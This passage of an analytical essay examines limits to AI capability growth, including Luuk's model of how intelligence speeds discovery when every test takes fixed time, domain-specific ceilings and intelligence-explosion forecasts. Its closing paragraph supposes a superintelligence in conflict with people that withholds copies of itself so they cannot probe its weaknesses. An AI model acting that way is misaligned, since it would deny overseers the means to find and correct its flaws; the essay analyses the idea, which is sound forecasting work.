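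The report also leaves open how much other bottlenecks will matter. Besides the abstraction barrier and the difficulty of testing very capable systems, these include shortages of good training data, the cost of chips and energy, weaknesses of neural networks and deliberate slowdowns. Research may also get harder as a field matures. The report cites an estimate that maintaining the historical growth in transistors per chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold per year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. However, this would speed up only the thinking, because the new researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

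### A formula for the advantage of intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery when every idea needs a test.

1. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, and a share *r* of them are productive, meaning that adopting one would bring an immediate improvement.
2. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis. This probability is its intelligence.
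3. Otherwise, it picks at random and finds a productive hypothesis with probability *r*.
4. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is.

The chance that a pick is productive is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. If the chance is 50%, the agent needs two tests on average, and if it is 10%, it needs ten. Comparing an agent of high intelligence β_h with one of low intelligence β_l gives

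speed-up = [β_h + (1 − β_h)*r*] / [β_l + (1 − β_l)*r*]

For intelligences of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Productive share (*r*) | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| close to 0% | almost 9 |

If every hypothesis is productive, intelligence makes no difference. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage grows, but it never exceeds β_h/β_l, which is 9 in this case.

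Luuk also ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. Most of the simulations added duds that could never help. The table gives the average time the agents took to make all the improvements they could find, for the four simulations without added authorisation delays.

| Simulation | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much already known, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
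| Much already known, 3 duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Little known, 9 duds per real hypothesis, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Little known, 9 duds per real hypothesis, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a very fast rise to superintelligence. Adding duds increases the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but almost entirely because the less intelligent agent slows down, while the more intelligent one takes about as long as before. In the last simulation, where each test takes 100 units of time, even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, points out that clinical trials take years, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

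The waiting time is a real limit for any agent that has to do slow experiments. The cap on the speed-up is much less informative, because it follows from the choice of scale. Intelligence is measured as a probability, which can't exceed 1, so the best possible agent can never be more than 1/β_l times as fast as one with intelligence β_l. The cap is 10 if people have an intelligence of 0.1, and 1,000 if they have an intelligence of 0.001. The model doesn't determine which value is right, and nobody has measured it. In Luuk's simulations, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 was up to 82 times as fast as one that picked almost entirely at random.

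The model also leaves out some ways a more intelligent agent might pull ahead. All agents choose from the same hypotheses, so none can think of an idea that the others can't. They also all reject any change that doesn't bring an immediate improvement, so none would set out to make two changes that each do harm alone but help a great deal together. Luuk reports that all the agents reach about the same final level, but since they share this rule, the result doesn't show that a different kind of agent couldn't go higher.

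The assumption that tests always take the same time matters most. Luuk defends it by noting that a new experimental method is itself a hypothesis that needs testing, but acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation doesn't allow for. If the more intelligent agent in the last simulation first spent 300 units developing an instrument that made every test ten times as fast, it would finish after about 400 units instead of 979. If the other agent didn't think of the instrument, the speed-up would be 22, well above the supposed cap of 9.

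### What each reading implies for long-term forecasts

The incompleteness claim, that every agent fails on some problems, rules out an all-knowing machine, but serious forecasts of superintelligence don't predict one.

The sparse-coverage claim, that every agent fails on nearly all possible problems, also has little bearing on these forecasts, because nearly all of those problems have no pattern. An AI system could surpass people at everything they care about and still fail on nearly all possible problems.

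A ceiling on capability would change the forecasts only if it were low. The best-supported ceilings come from the problems themselves and differ greatly between domains.

| Domain | Room for improvement on people | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | none | people can already play perfectly |
| Weather on a given day next year | almost none | chaos |
| New medicines | probably large, but slow to reach | clinical trials take years |
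| Mathematics and software | probably large | computers can check much of the work quickly |

Predictions that treat intelligence as a single quantity leave out these differences. AI could transform mathematics within a few years and leave long-range weather forecasts about as poor as they are now. Medicine might progress at a rate somewhere in between, which would depend largely on clinical trials.

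It is harder to say whether one system could gain an advantage in every domain that matters. Where human performance leaves no room for improvement, the system could only match people, which would do it little harm. Elsewhere, it wouldn't need to be the best specialist, since it could use or build specialised programs. But people can use such programs too, so the system would have to outperform people equipped with good tools. Genewein and colleagues note that this means the level of human performance to beat changes over time.

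If success in each domain is independent, a system is also much less likely to lead in every domain than in most of them. If 50 domains matter and a system has a 95% chance of leading in each, it has only about an 8% chance of leading in all 50. If the same abilities determine success in most of the domains, that chance could be close to 95%. Many real problems share structure, so some dependence is likely, but nobody knows how much.

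Many forecasts about AI don't require machines to surpass people at everything. An intelligence explosion, for example, requires them to excel only at designing better machines. A system could start such an explosion while still worse than people at diplomacy or poetry. Its blind spots would stop the process only if they affected AI research and neither people nor other systems could make up for them.

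Blind spots matter more in a conflict, because an opponent can look for them. A superintelligence might have weaknesses like KataGo's, so it could lose some contests with people even if it had a large lead over them. But the researchers who found KataGo's weakness could practise against copies of the program, and a superintelligence might not let people do the same.
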